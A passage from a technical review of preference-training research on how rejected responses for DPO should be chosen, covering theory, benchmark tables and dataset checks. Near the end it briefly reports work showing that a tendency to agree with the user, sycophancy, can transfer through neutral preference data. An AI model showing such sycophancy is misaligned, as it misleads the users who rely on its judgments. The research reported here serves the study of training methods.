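| All six methods | 6.6 | 19.0% | 5.5% |

The prefix method, which asks for a bad answer outright, raised the AlpacaEval score by about five points and had little effect on the other two tests, but it made the model less harmless. In a separate comparison on safety prompts, Yi-6B-Chat's win rate against the model trained on all six kinds of pair fell from 48.4% to 35.9% after training with the prefix method.

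The full combination has a modest lead. It scored 2.1 points higher than the prefix method on AlpacaEval, where each score has a standard error of 1.5, and the confidence intervals on Arena-Hard overlap. PopAlign also creates six pairs per prompt, so its model probably trained on more data than the models in the other rows, and the benefit may not come from variety alone.

The team also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the same pairs, which raised its MT-Bench score from 8.0 to 8.2. Training it on UltraFeedback's own pairs lowered the score to 5.8. Weak chosen responses could explain some of that drop, but D'Oosterlinck and colleagues trained the same model on UltraFeedback pairs with DPO and didn't see a similar drop, so the 5.8 may depend on the training settings.

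### A theory of what the rejected response should contain

*Differential Information* (Won, Lee and colleagues, 2025) gives a theoretical reason to expect that instruction-following and factual knowledge need different training. The formulas and results below come from the first version, published in May 2025. A revision from October 2025 is titled *Differential Information Distribution*.

Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the probability of response $y$ under the reference model, and $\pi^*(y)$ its probability under the target, the model that training should ideally produce. The differential information distribution is the ratio between them, scaled so that its values add up to one:

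$$q(y) = \frac{1}{Z}\cdot\frac{\pi^*(y)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)}, \qquad Z = \sum_{y'}\frac{\pi^*(y')}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y')}$$

A response has high probability under $q$ if training should make it many times more likely, even if it remains rare in the model's output. If training were meant only to make the model write safe text, $q$ would be a distribution over safe texts.

The theory also gives a formula for the ideal source of rejected responses. If the chosen responses are samples from the reference model, DPO arrives at the target when the rejected ones come from

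$$\pi_l(y) = \frac{1}{Z_l}\cdot\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\beta}}{\pi^*(y)^{\beta}}$$

$Z_l$ again scales the values so that they add up to one. This source resembles the reference model but produces more of the responses that training should make rarer. The next table shows two cases with three possible responses and $\beta = 1$. In one, the target spreads probability more evenly than the reference model does, and in the other it concentrates probability on the response that was already most likely.

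| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Flatter target | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Its differential information | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Its ideal rejected responses | 0.77 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Sharper target | 0.90 | 0.08 | 0.02 |
| Its differential information | 0.76 | 0.14 | 0.10 |
| Its ideal rejected responses | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The ideal rejected response is usually A, the model's habitual answer, when the target is flatter, and usually one of the alternatives to A when the target is sharper.

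Neither case requires rejected responses worse than anything the model would write. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a common setting, the ideal rejected responses for the flatter target are 62% A, 29% B and 9% C, almost the same as the reference model's own output. The formula also describes rejected responses drawn independently of the particular chosen response, so it doesn't show how to make one by degrading the chosen response.

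### High and low entropy

Entropy measures how widely a distribution spreads its probability. It is zero when one response has all the probability and highest when every response is equally likely. In the table, the reference model has an entropy of 0.90. The differential information has an entropy of 1.01 for the flatter target and 0.71 for the sharper one.

Won and colleagues argue that this pattern is general. When differential information has high entropy, many responses should become more likely, so training moves probability from the model's most likely responses to a wider range of others. When it has low entropy, training should make a few responses more likely. They support the claim with a qualitative argument rather than a proof.

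Won and colleagues expect general instruction-following to resemble writing a birthday speech, which can be done well in many ways and is judged on qualities such as tone, structure and humor. They see likelihood displacement as a natural part of learning to follow instructions. If the chosen responses were already close to the model's most likely responses, spreading probability more widely will make them less likely. When a question has only one right answer, such as the date of a battle, a model that already answers correctly should instead give that answer a higher probability after training.

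They tested this by training Mistral-7B-v0.3 on two instruction datasets, Magpie-Pro and Magpie-G27, with standard DPO and a variant called DPO-PG. DPO-PG raises the chosen response's probability without raising the rejected one's, which should sharpen the distribution. They tried standard DPO with four values of $\beta$.

- On Arena-Hard, standard DPO scored between 18.5% and 23.4% with Magpie-Pro, and DPO-PG scored 19.6%. With Magpie-G27, the scores were 25.4% to 30.0% and 24.0%.
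- On WildBench, which rates answers to real users' requests, standard DPO scored between 1,137 and 1,149 across both datasets. DPO-PG scored 1,130 with each.
- Across eight question-answering benchmarks, DPO-PG ranked higher than standard DPO.

Estimated entropy was lower for DPO-PG in all but one comparison, and the researchers think the exception is probably a measurement error. Results with Gemma-2-9B were similar. The researchers conclude that high-entropy information matters for open-ended instruction-following and low-entropy information for questions that depend on knowledge.

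The evidence that entropy itself helps is weaker than the evidence from comparing the two losses. In both datasets, the standard DPO run with the highest entropy had the lowest Arena-Hard score of the four, though it should have done well if higher entropy improved instruction-following. DPO-PG also prevents likelihood displacement directly, so its advantage on knowledge questions could come from preserving good answers, regardless of entropy. The summary score for question answering is based on each method's rank, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was.

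Won and colleagues changed the loss but kept the same pairs, so they did not compare rejected responses written from scratch with ones derived from the chosen response. Any link between their theory and these two kinds is an inference. Responses written from scratch differ from the chosen response in many ways, so they might teach a broad, high-entropy preference, while a copy with one wrong date might teach a narrow one. If so, responses written from scratch would suit open-ended requests and edited copies would suit factual questions. This resembles the proposed trade-off, but the reason would be the breadth of the contrast, not the poor quality of the rejected text. A large set of edited copies with many kinds of fault could also teach a broad preference.

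### When the rejected answer is correct

The clearest case of harm to factual answers involves rejected responses sampled from the model being trained. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, tried to teach models new facts by first training them on synthetic texts about the facts and then using DPO to improve recall. The chosen response was a reference answer based on the source text, and the rejected one was the model's own answer to the same question.

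This works if the model's answer is wrong, but the model had already learned many of the facts in the first stage. About two-thirds of the rejected responses were factually correct in an experiment based on the reading test QuALITY, as were 85% in one based on AToKE, a test of facts that change over time. The paired responses differed mainly in length, wording and format, so DPO taught the model the reference answers' style and made it less likely to state facts it had just learned.

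Yamamoto and Kawahara's correction, called style-debiased DPO, starts with a judge that scores how well the rejected response agrees with the facts. If it is wrong, the pair stays as it is. If it is correct, the pair is reversed, so the model's own answer becomes the chosen one. With $\Delta = \rho_w - \rho_l$ for the original order, the basic loss for each pair is

$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases} -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) & \text{if the rejected response is wrong}\\[2pt] -\dfrac{p}{1-p}\,\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta) & \text{if it is correct}\end{cases}$$

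where $p$ is the share of pairs whose rejected response is wrong. Suppose that two pairs in five have a wrong rejected response. Each reversed pair then has a weight of 0.4/0.6, or two-thirds. The two ordinary pairs push the style toward the reference answers with a total weight of 2, and the three reversed pairs push it back with a total weight of 3 × 2/3 = 2. The pushes on style cancel, and the factual contrast in the first two pairs remains.

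The cancellation is exact only at the start of training, and only if the difference in style is the same in every pair. The version the researchers trained also gives more weight to confident judgments and adds a penalty if a correct response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model.

On QuALITY, the model answered multiple-choice questions from memory about 265 articles. The table shows each method's best checkpoint. SamPO is a version of DPO that removes the effect of length by comparing equal numbers of tokens from both responses.

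| Training | QuALITY accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before learning the articles | 41.24% |
| After the first stage | 56.21% |
| Then DPO, original settings | 52.77% |
| Then DPO, lowest learning rate tried | 56.53% |
| Then SamPO | 57.32% |
| Then style-debiased DPO | 59.17% |

Standard DPO never did clearly better than skipping the preference stage. Discarding the pairs with a correct rejected response, which were mislabeled, didn't fix this. The best result was 56.45%, because the model still learned the difference in style from the remaining pairs. Correcting for length recovered part of the gain, though SamPO's typical answer was two words long. The model trained with style-debiased DPO wrote about 200 words and included the details it had retained.

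Style-debiased DPO averaged 58.55% across three random seeds, with a standard deviation of 1.75. All three runs beat the first stage, but the size of the improvement is uncertain, and the researchers chose each run's best checkpoint by its test score.

The contrast was larger on AToKE, which asks for both the old and the new version of a fact, such as who held an office in a given year. Accuracy was 88.5% after the first stage. Standard DPO lowered it to 73.8%, while style-debiased DPO raised it to 98.2%. Two other models, Qwen3-8B and Gemma4-E2B, showed the same pattern. The AToKE results come from a single seed, and GPT-5 mini both judged the training pairs and graded the final answers.

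The mechanism in these experiments was the reverse of the one originally hypothesized. The sampled rejected responses harmed factual accuracy because too many of them were correct, and the harm was greatest on AToKE, which had the largest share of correct ones. That share depends on the model's existing knowledge, so if the model gets most of the questions wrong, its own answers are useful rejected responses.

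Degrading the reference answer might be a simpler remedy than reversing pairs. If a model changed only "Canberra" to "Sydney", both responses would have the same style and almost the same length, and the rejected one would certainly be wrong. Yamamoto and Kawahara didn't test this. As with any planted error, the model being trained may not tend to make this kind of mistake.

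## How bad should the rejected response be, and does that explain the differences?

The similarity between a chosen and a rejected response is separate from the gap in their quality. Changing one word can make an answer much worse, and two equally good answers can share almost no words. Most experiments on rejected responses change both similarity and the quality gap at once. Making the rejected response even worse seems to add little once it is clearly worse than the chosen one, so the quality gap probably explains only some of the differences between methods.

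### Similar text, different quality

The basil prompt required exactly three bullet points and no commas. The chosen response recommended a glass of water, a loose plastic bag and a place on the counter. The table shows four possible rejected responses.

| | Small quality gap | Large quality gap |
|---|---|---|
| Similar text | The same bullet points with one comma | The same bullet points, except that the glass goes in the freezer |
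| Different text | Three good bullet points about a damp towel, with one comma | The vague paragraph about herbs |

Asking for slight flaws, as in the MediPhi recipe, should mostly produce rejected responses that are similar to the chosen ones and only slightly worse. Pairing a large model with a tiny one should mostly make the rejected response much worse and its text different. If one dataset trains a better model than the other, either the similarity or the quality gap could be the reason. The same doubt applies to D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' comparison, because GPT-4 Turbo's independent answers were probably better than its revisions as well as less similar to Llama's answers. A researcher could test the quality gap alone by comparing the comma copy with the freezer copy.

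Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, measure the two properties separately. Distance has two parts, the number of token edits between the responses, $d_{\text{edit}}$, and the difference between their log-probabilities under the reference model, $d_{\text{prob}}$. The quality gap $\Delta r$ is the difference between their scores from a reward model. The distance-calibrated reward margin combines them:

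$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta r) - 0.5}{d_{\text{edit}} + d_{\text{prob}} + 1}$$

It is high when the gap is wide and the responses differ in little else. The next table shows results for LLaMA-3.2-1B-Instruct trained on several datasets with the same prompts. The last column is the length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate.

| Source of the pairs | Edit distance | Reward gap | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
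| No preference training | – | – | 14.2% |
| Samples from the model itself | 434 | 0.042 | 22.8% |
| Samples from Gemma-2-9B | 370 | 0.017 | 24.6% |
| Samples from Mistral-7B | 526 | 0.021 | 19.4% |
| One response each from Gemma and Mistral, ranked by the reward model | 542 | 0.020 | 20.0% |
| The same responses, with Gemma's always chosen | 542 | 0.010 | 10.3% |

Gemma's samples had a fairly small reward gap but the shortest edit distance, and they gave the best result. Across a larger set of training runs, improvement on AlpacaEval had a correlation of 0.59 with the combined measure, −0.51 with edit distance, −0.55 with the difference in log-probability and 0.43 with the reward gap. Something other than distance could explain Gemma's result, though, since Gemma is also a stronger model than Mistral and probably wrote better chosen responses.

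The last two datasets contain the same texts, so similarity can't explain the drop of almost ten points. The reward model had scored Mistral's response higher in about 30% of the pairs, and always labeling Gemma's response as chosen reversed those labels. It also meant that which model wrote a response always determined its label, and the trained model learned differences in style between Gemma and Mistral.

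Huang and Goyal then picked new pairs from the existing samples to maximize their measure, and the resulting models improved further. For LLaMA-3.2's own samples, the two responses in each new pair were more similar (an edit distance of 356) but also had a smaller gap (0.036). The improvement despite the smaller gap is some evidence that similarity itself matters.

### The case for the chosen response

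Pan and colleagues argue that the quality of the chosen response matters most. If chosen and rejected responses are independent draws from the distributions $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$, the model that minimizes the DPO loss is

$$\pi_{\text{DPO}}(y\mid x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi_w(y\mid x)}{\pi_l(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\beta}\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$$

The symbol $\propto$ means "proportional to". DPO makes a response more likely if it is common among the chosen responses and rare among the rejected ones.

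Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, from A, the best, to D, the worst. The reference model writes each equally often, and $\beta$ is 1. A makes up 60% of the chosen responses, B 38%, and C and D 1% each. The table shows the result with three sources of rejected responses.

| Rejected responses | A after DPO | B after DPO | C or D after DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% A, 20% B, 60% C, 10% D | 75% | 24% | 1% |
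| 10% A, 20% B, 10% C, 60% D | 75% | 24% | 1% |
| 30% A, 10% B, 50% C, 10% D | 34% | 64% | 2% |

In the formula, replacing most of the poor answers with terrible ones makes no difference to A or B, so Pan and colleagues expect the quality of rejected responses to have a limited effect. But the formula is very sensitive to how many good answers the dataset rejects. When A appears more often among the rejected responses, training makes B the usual answer.

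Pan and colleagues also think it unreasonable to expect a model to become much better than its chosen responses. Their formula reproduces the chosen distribution exactly when $\beta$ is 1 and the rejected responses come from the reference model, but at smaller values of $\beta$ it can favor a response much more strongly than the chosen data does. Suppose the only possible answers are A and B, the reference model writes each half the time, and A makes up 50% of the chosen responses and 40% of the rejected ones. With $\beta$ at 0.1, the odds of A become $1.5^{10}$, or about 58 to 1, so the model would write A 98% of the time. Real training usually stops well short of this minimum of the loss.

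To test the theory, they took five responses to each prompt, ranked them with a reward model, and trained Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model built on Llama 3.1. The results below are for about 42,000 UltraFeedback prompts, averaged over three runs.

| Chosen response | Rejected response | AlpacaEval | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 12.7% | 74.3% |
| Best | Worst | 36.5% | 77.4% |
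| Best | Low | 34.5% | 76.9% |
| Best | Medium | 34.2% | 76.7% |
| Best | High | 33.6% | 76.0% |
| High | Worst | 30.9% | 77.0% |
| Medium | Worst | 26.7% | 75.8% |
| Low | Worst | 25.8% | 76.5% |

The chosen response moved the AlpacaEval score by 10.7 points, and the rejected response moved it by 2.9. On IFEval the two effects were about equal, at 1.6 and 1.4 points. On a smaller dataset, Open Assistant 2, the chosen response mattered more for instruction-following. Every combination of chosen and rejected responses lowered the IFEval score, by 7.8 points with low-quality chosen responses and by 1.6 to 2.9 points with the best ones.

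Changing the chosen response also changes the gap, so Pan and colleagues ran another test in which they swapped only the rejected responses. Widening the gap from 1.9 to 3.5 points on the reward model's scale added 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and 0.4 on IFEval. In a second set, widening it from 1.3 to 4.5 added 0.8 on AlpacaEval and 0.9 on IFEval. By contrast, raising the quality of both responses while keeping the gap roughly constant added 7 to 9 points on AlpacaEval and 2 to 3 on IFEval. This evidence is about independent responses, because they didn't use edited copies.

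### When DPO becomes ordinary fine-tuning

In one case, the rejected response has almost no effect. The chosen responses stay fixed, and the model produces fresh rejected responses as it trains. If $\beta$ is small, the weight in the DPO gradient stays close to one half for every pair, so the average downward push is proportional to

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[\nabla_\theta \log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big] = \sum_y \nabla_\theta\, \pi_\theta(y\mid x) = \nabla_\theta\, 1 = 0$$

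The probabilities of all responses add up to one, so the effects of pushing down random samples from the model cancel out on average. That leaves the upward push on the chosen responses, as in ordinary fine-tuning, and a small penalty for moving away from the reference model. In Pan and colleagues' experiment on UltraFeedback, this form of DPO scored 74.5% on IFEval and 37.6% on AlpacaEval, while fine-tuning scored 74.1% and 35.8%.

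The pushes cancel only if the samples are fresh and nobody has selected them for being bad. He and colleagues trained the same model on a fixed dataset in which other models wrote every chosen response and the rejected responses were the model's own low scorers. Its average on three benchmarks was 15.9, about a point lower than before training. When the chosen and rejected responses were both the model's own, the average was 29.4. They suspect the first score was low because the model learned superficial patterns in its own responses. Selecting low scorers also keeps the pushes from canceling, and a fixed set of samples becomes outdated as the model changes.

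### Which low scorer to reject

In *Finding the Sweet Spot*, the researchers varied the gap but took every response from the model being trained. For each prompt, they drew 200 samples, scored them with a reward model, and calculated the mean score $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. They then took the samples closest to seven points: the minimum, the maximum, $\mu$, $\mu \pm \sigma$, and $\mu \pm 2\sigma$. Seven points give 21 possible pairs, so they trained 21 versions of each of four models.

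Their rule is to choose a response at $\mu+2\sigma$ or the maximum, and to reject one at $\mu-2\sigma$ instead of the minimum. They repeated part of the experiment on Llama-3-8B-Instruct with 400 samples per prompt. The table shows the model's length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate after training with the highest-scoring response always as the chosen one. Before training, the win rate was 23.8%.

| Score of the rejected response | Win rate |
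|---|---|
| Minimum | 42.0% |
| $\mu-2\sigma$ | 49.1% |
| $\mu-\sigma$ | 48.3% |
| $\mu$ | 48.2% |
| $\mu+\sigma$ | 42.3% |
| $\mu+2\sigma$ | 28.4% |

Rejecting an average response worked almost as well as rejecting one at $\mu-2\sigma$, and the difference of 0.9 points could be chance. The results therefore support a looser rule of avoiding both the very worst sample and anything much above average. The researchers blame overfitting for the poor result from rejecting the worst sample, because those pairs had the lowest training loss but didn't produce the best model. The worst of 400 samples may also be too unusual to teach the model much about ordinary mistakes.

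For smaller budgets, they use the lowest-scoring of five random samples as the rejected response and the highest-scoring of all the samples as the chosen one. They call this a stand-in for $\mu-2\sigma$, but the lowest of five draws from a normal distribution is on average only about 1.2 standard deviations below the mean. The method probably works because the rejected response's exact position in the score distribution matters little.

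A study by He and colleagues also favors a moderate gap between chosen and rejected responses. A language model scored the responses from 0 to 9. On average across the study's benchmarks, gaps of 2 or 3 points gave results 1.3 points better than gaps of 1 point and 5.4 points better than gaps of 4 or more. With the gaps kept the same, chosen responses that scored at least 8 gave results 9.4 points better than those that scored 6 or less.

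The penalty for large gaps is hard to reconcile with Pan and colleagues' results, since they got their highest AlpacaEval score by pairing the best response with the worst. One possible reason is that He and colleagues drew half of their responses from the model in training and half from other models, many of them probably stronger. Pairs with a large gap may therefore often have matched a strong response from another model with a poor one from the model in training, and such pairs did very badly in their other test. When He and colleagues added their rules one at a time, the moderate gap also accounted for only 0.45 of the total gain of 5.3 points, while higher absolute quality accounted for 1.4.

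### Weak answers that improve a stronger model

In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) argue that the difference between two responses can improve a model even if neither is better than what the model already writes. They first tested this with an easily counted feature, the number of bold headings in a response from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct.

| Training | Bold headings per response |
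|---|---|
| None | 5.9 |
| Fine-tuning on responses with three | 4.4 |
| DPO, three headings chosen over two | 81.1 |
| DPO, two headings chosen over three | 1.1 |
| DPO, both responses with three | 6.1 |

Fine-tuning taught the model to imitate the responses, but DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. This also suggests that training on a contrast may not limit how far a model exaggerates it. One of Pan and colleagues' theorems states that DPO doesn't change the probability of responses that never appear in the data, but this doesn't hold for real language models because all their responses depend on the same weights.

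A more practical test used Tülu-3-8B-SFT, the model that Pan and colleagues trained. Qwen2.5-3B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen2.5-1.5B the rejected ones. Before DPO, Tülu averaged 57.2 across eleven benchmarks, about the same as Qwen2.5-3B's 57.5. DPO on the Qwen pairs raised Tülu's average to 63.4, while Tülu 3's original preference data, for which GPT-4o ranked answers from much stronger models, raised it to 63.0. However, the original data was better for instruction-following, with an IFEval score of 80.4% compared with 78.6% for the Qwen pairs.

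The researchers then tried all 21 pairings of seven Qwen2.5 models and had GPT-4o rate the responses from 1 to 5. Results improved as the gap between the chosen and rejected responses' ratings widened to about 0.55 points, then leveled off. Two pairings made Tülu worse. Both used the 72-billion-parameter model's responses as the chosen ones, and the rejected ones came from the 32- or 14-billion-parameter model. In each case, both the chosen and the rejected responses became less likely during training. Geng and colleagues suspect that the rejected responses were so much better than Tülu's own that training suppressed good behavior.

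They also prove a version of their claim for logistic regression, a simple classifier that separates two classes with a flat boundary. Let $\alpha$ be the cosine of the angle between a classifier's weights and the ideal weights, so a perfect classifier has $\alpha = 1$. A student with alignment $\alpha_0$ learns to prefer the labels of one teacher, with alignment $\alpha_c$, to those of a weaker one, with alignment $\alpha_r$. With suitable training settings, the student very likely improves if

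$$(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2) > \alpha_0 N$$

where $N$ measures how far the difference between the teachers' errors points in the same direction as the student's own errors. If the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate, the alignments are about 0.81, 0.59 and 0.31, and the left side is about 0.10. Unrelated errors are almost at right angles when there are many dimensions, so $N$ is usually close to zero. With more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs can improve the student.

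The differences between two language models may be less random than this. Curci and colleagues trained six older models on data in which responses from Qwen3-4B were chosen over those from Qwen3-0.6B. Half the models got worse, and the others stayed about the same or gained much less than from the original judge-ranked data. A pair of models can also pass on unwanted traits. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that preference data with neutral content can transfer a tendency to agree with the user.

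### How both claims can hold

Pan and colleagues conclude that the rejected response matters little, while Geng and colleagues conclude that the model learns from the difference between the responses. Both groups trained the same model, so the choice of model doesn't explain the disagreement. The benchmarks may explain part of it, because the chosen response had its largest effect on AlpacaEval, which is one of the eleven tests in Geng and colleagues' average. Pan and colleagues' own results show that a weak contrast can help. Training with low-quality responses as the chosen ones and the worst responses as the rejected ones doubled the AlpacaEval score and raised IFEval by 2.2 points.

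Both claims can be true under these conditions:

- The gap is already wide enough to give a clear signal, so making the rejected response worse adds little.
- The chosen response is not much worse than what the model already writes. Better chosen responses can still improve chat scores.
- The rejected response does not mainly show behavior that the model should keep or learn.
- Quality, and not just authorship or style, separates the two responses.

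*Olmo 3* reports results that fit both claims. Using better models to generate responses didn't improve its judge-ranked data until the quality gap between chosen and rejected responses was also taken into account. Combining those pairs with pairs from a large and a small model worked better than using either kind alone.

The difference in quality between chosen and rejected responses probably isn't enough to explain why related pairs often did better than independent ones. When Pan and colleagues changed only the rejected responses, AlpacaEval scores changed by at most 2.9 points. On a different test, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues' revised pairs beat independent ones by more than five points with DPO. But too small a difference in quality could explain why some edited copies, such as MediPhi's, barely helped.

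### Five checks before training

A dataset builder can find many of these problems before training. The ten pairs below are invented. In pairs 1 to 5, the rejected response is an edited copy of the chosen one, and in pairs 6 to 10, a smaller model wrote it independently.

| Pair | Words in chosen | Words in rejected | Shared words | Rejected response meets every constraint | Second judge agrees with label | Classifier without the prompt is right |
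|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 41 | 40 | No | No | No |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 48 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 60 | 54 | 54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 4 | 45 | 47 | 44 | Yes | No | No |
| 5 | 55 | 55 | 54 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 6 | 80 | 50 | 20 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 7 | 90 | 60 | 24 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 8 | 70 | 40 | 16 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 9 | 60 | 75 | 21 | Yes | No | Yes |
| 10 | 100 | 60 | 24 | No | Yes | Yes |

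Text overlap is twice the number of shared words divided by the total number of words in both responses. The length ratio is the chosen response's length divided by the rejected one's.

| Check | Edited copies | Independent answers | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean text overlap | 97% | 31% | 64% |
| Median length ratio | 1.00 | 1.60 | 1.06 |
| Rejected response meets every constraint | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 4 of 10 |
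| Second judge agrees | 3 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 7 of 10 |
| Classifier is right | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 8 of 10 |

The overall averages for overlap and length are misleading. No pair has an overlap close to 64%, and readers can't tell from a median length ratio of 1.06 that the chosen response is longer in four of the five independent pairs. The builder should therefore calculate every figure separately for each method. Length is worth checking even in carefully made datasets. In *Olmo 3*'s unfiltered data, the 80th percentile of the length difference was 538 tokens for judge-ranked pairs and 564 for pairs from a large and a small model.

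In pairs 4, 6, 8 and 9, the rejected response meets every constraint that a program can check, such as a word limit, so the model can't learn to obey those constraints from these pairs. It may still learn something about quality from pairs 6 and 8, since the second judge agrees with their labels. The builder should run the same checks on the chosen responses.

The second judge should be a different model from the one that made or labeled the pairs, and it should judge each pair in both orders. Some disagreement with the labels is normal. *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) reports that in 20–30% of pairs in popular datasets, the rejected response has a higher reward score than the chosen one. GPT-4o agreed with 80.5% of the labels that Geng and colleagues had assigned by model size.

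In pairs 1, 4 and 9, the judge prefers the rejected response. The constraint check shows that the rejected response in pair 1 breaks a constraint, so the builder can keep that pair if the chosen response obeys the constraint. In pairs 4 and 9, the rejected response meets every constraint, so the builder should probably drop both pairs.

For the last check, the builder trains a small classifier on part of the dataset to pick the chosen response without seeing the prompt, then tests it on the rest. It gets all five independent pairs right, including pair 9, where the chosen response is shorter and the second judge prefers the rejected one, so the classifier may have learned to recognize the smaller model's style. Five pairs are far too few to be sure. With 400 test pairs, an accuracy of 60% would have a standard error of about 2.4 points, small enough to distinguish it from guessing.

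If a classifier can identify rejected responses accurately without the prompt, that isn't always a problem, because some faults, such as broken sentences, are visible in the response alone. But it can't determine whether a comma breaks a constraint without the prompt that forbids commas. The most informative test therefore uses pairs whose only intended fault is a broken constraint. If the classifier is still accurate on those pairs, the builder can have several other models rewrite some of the rejected responses and then repeat the test.
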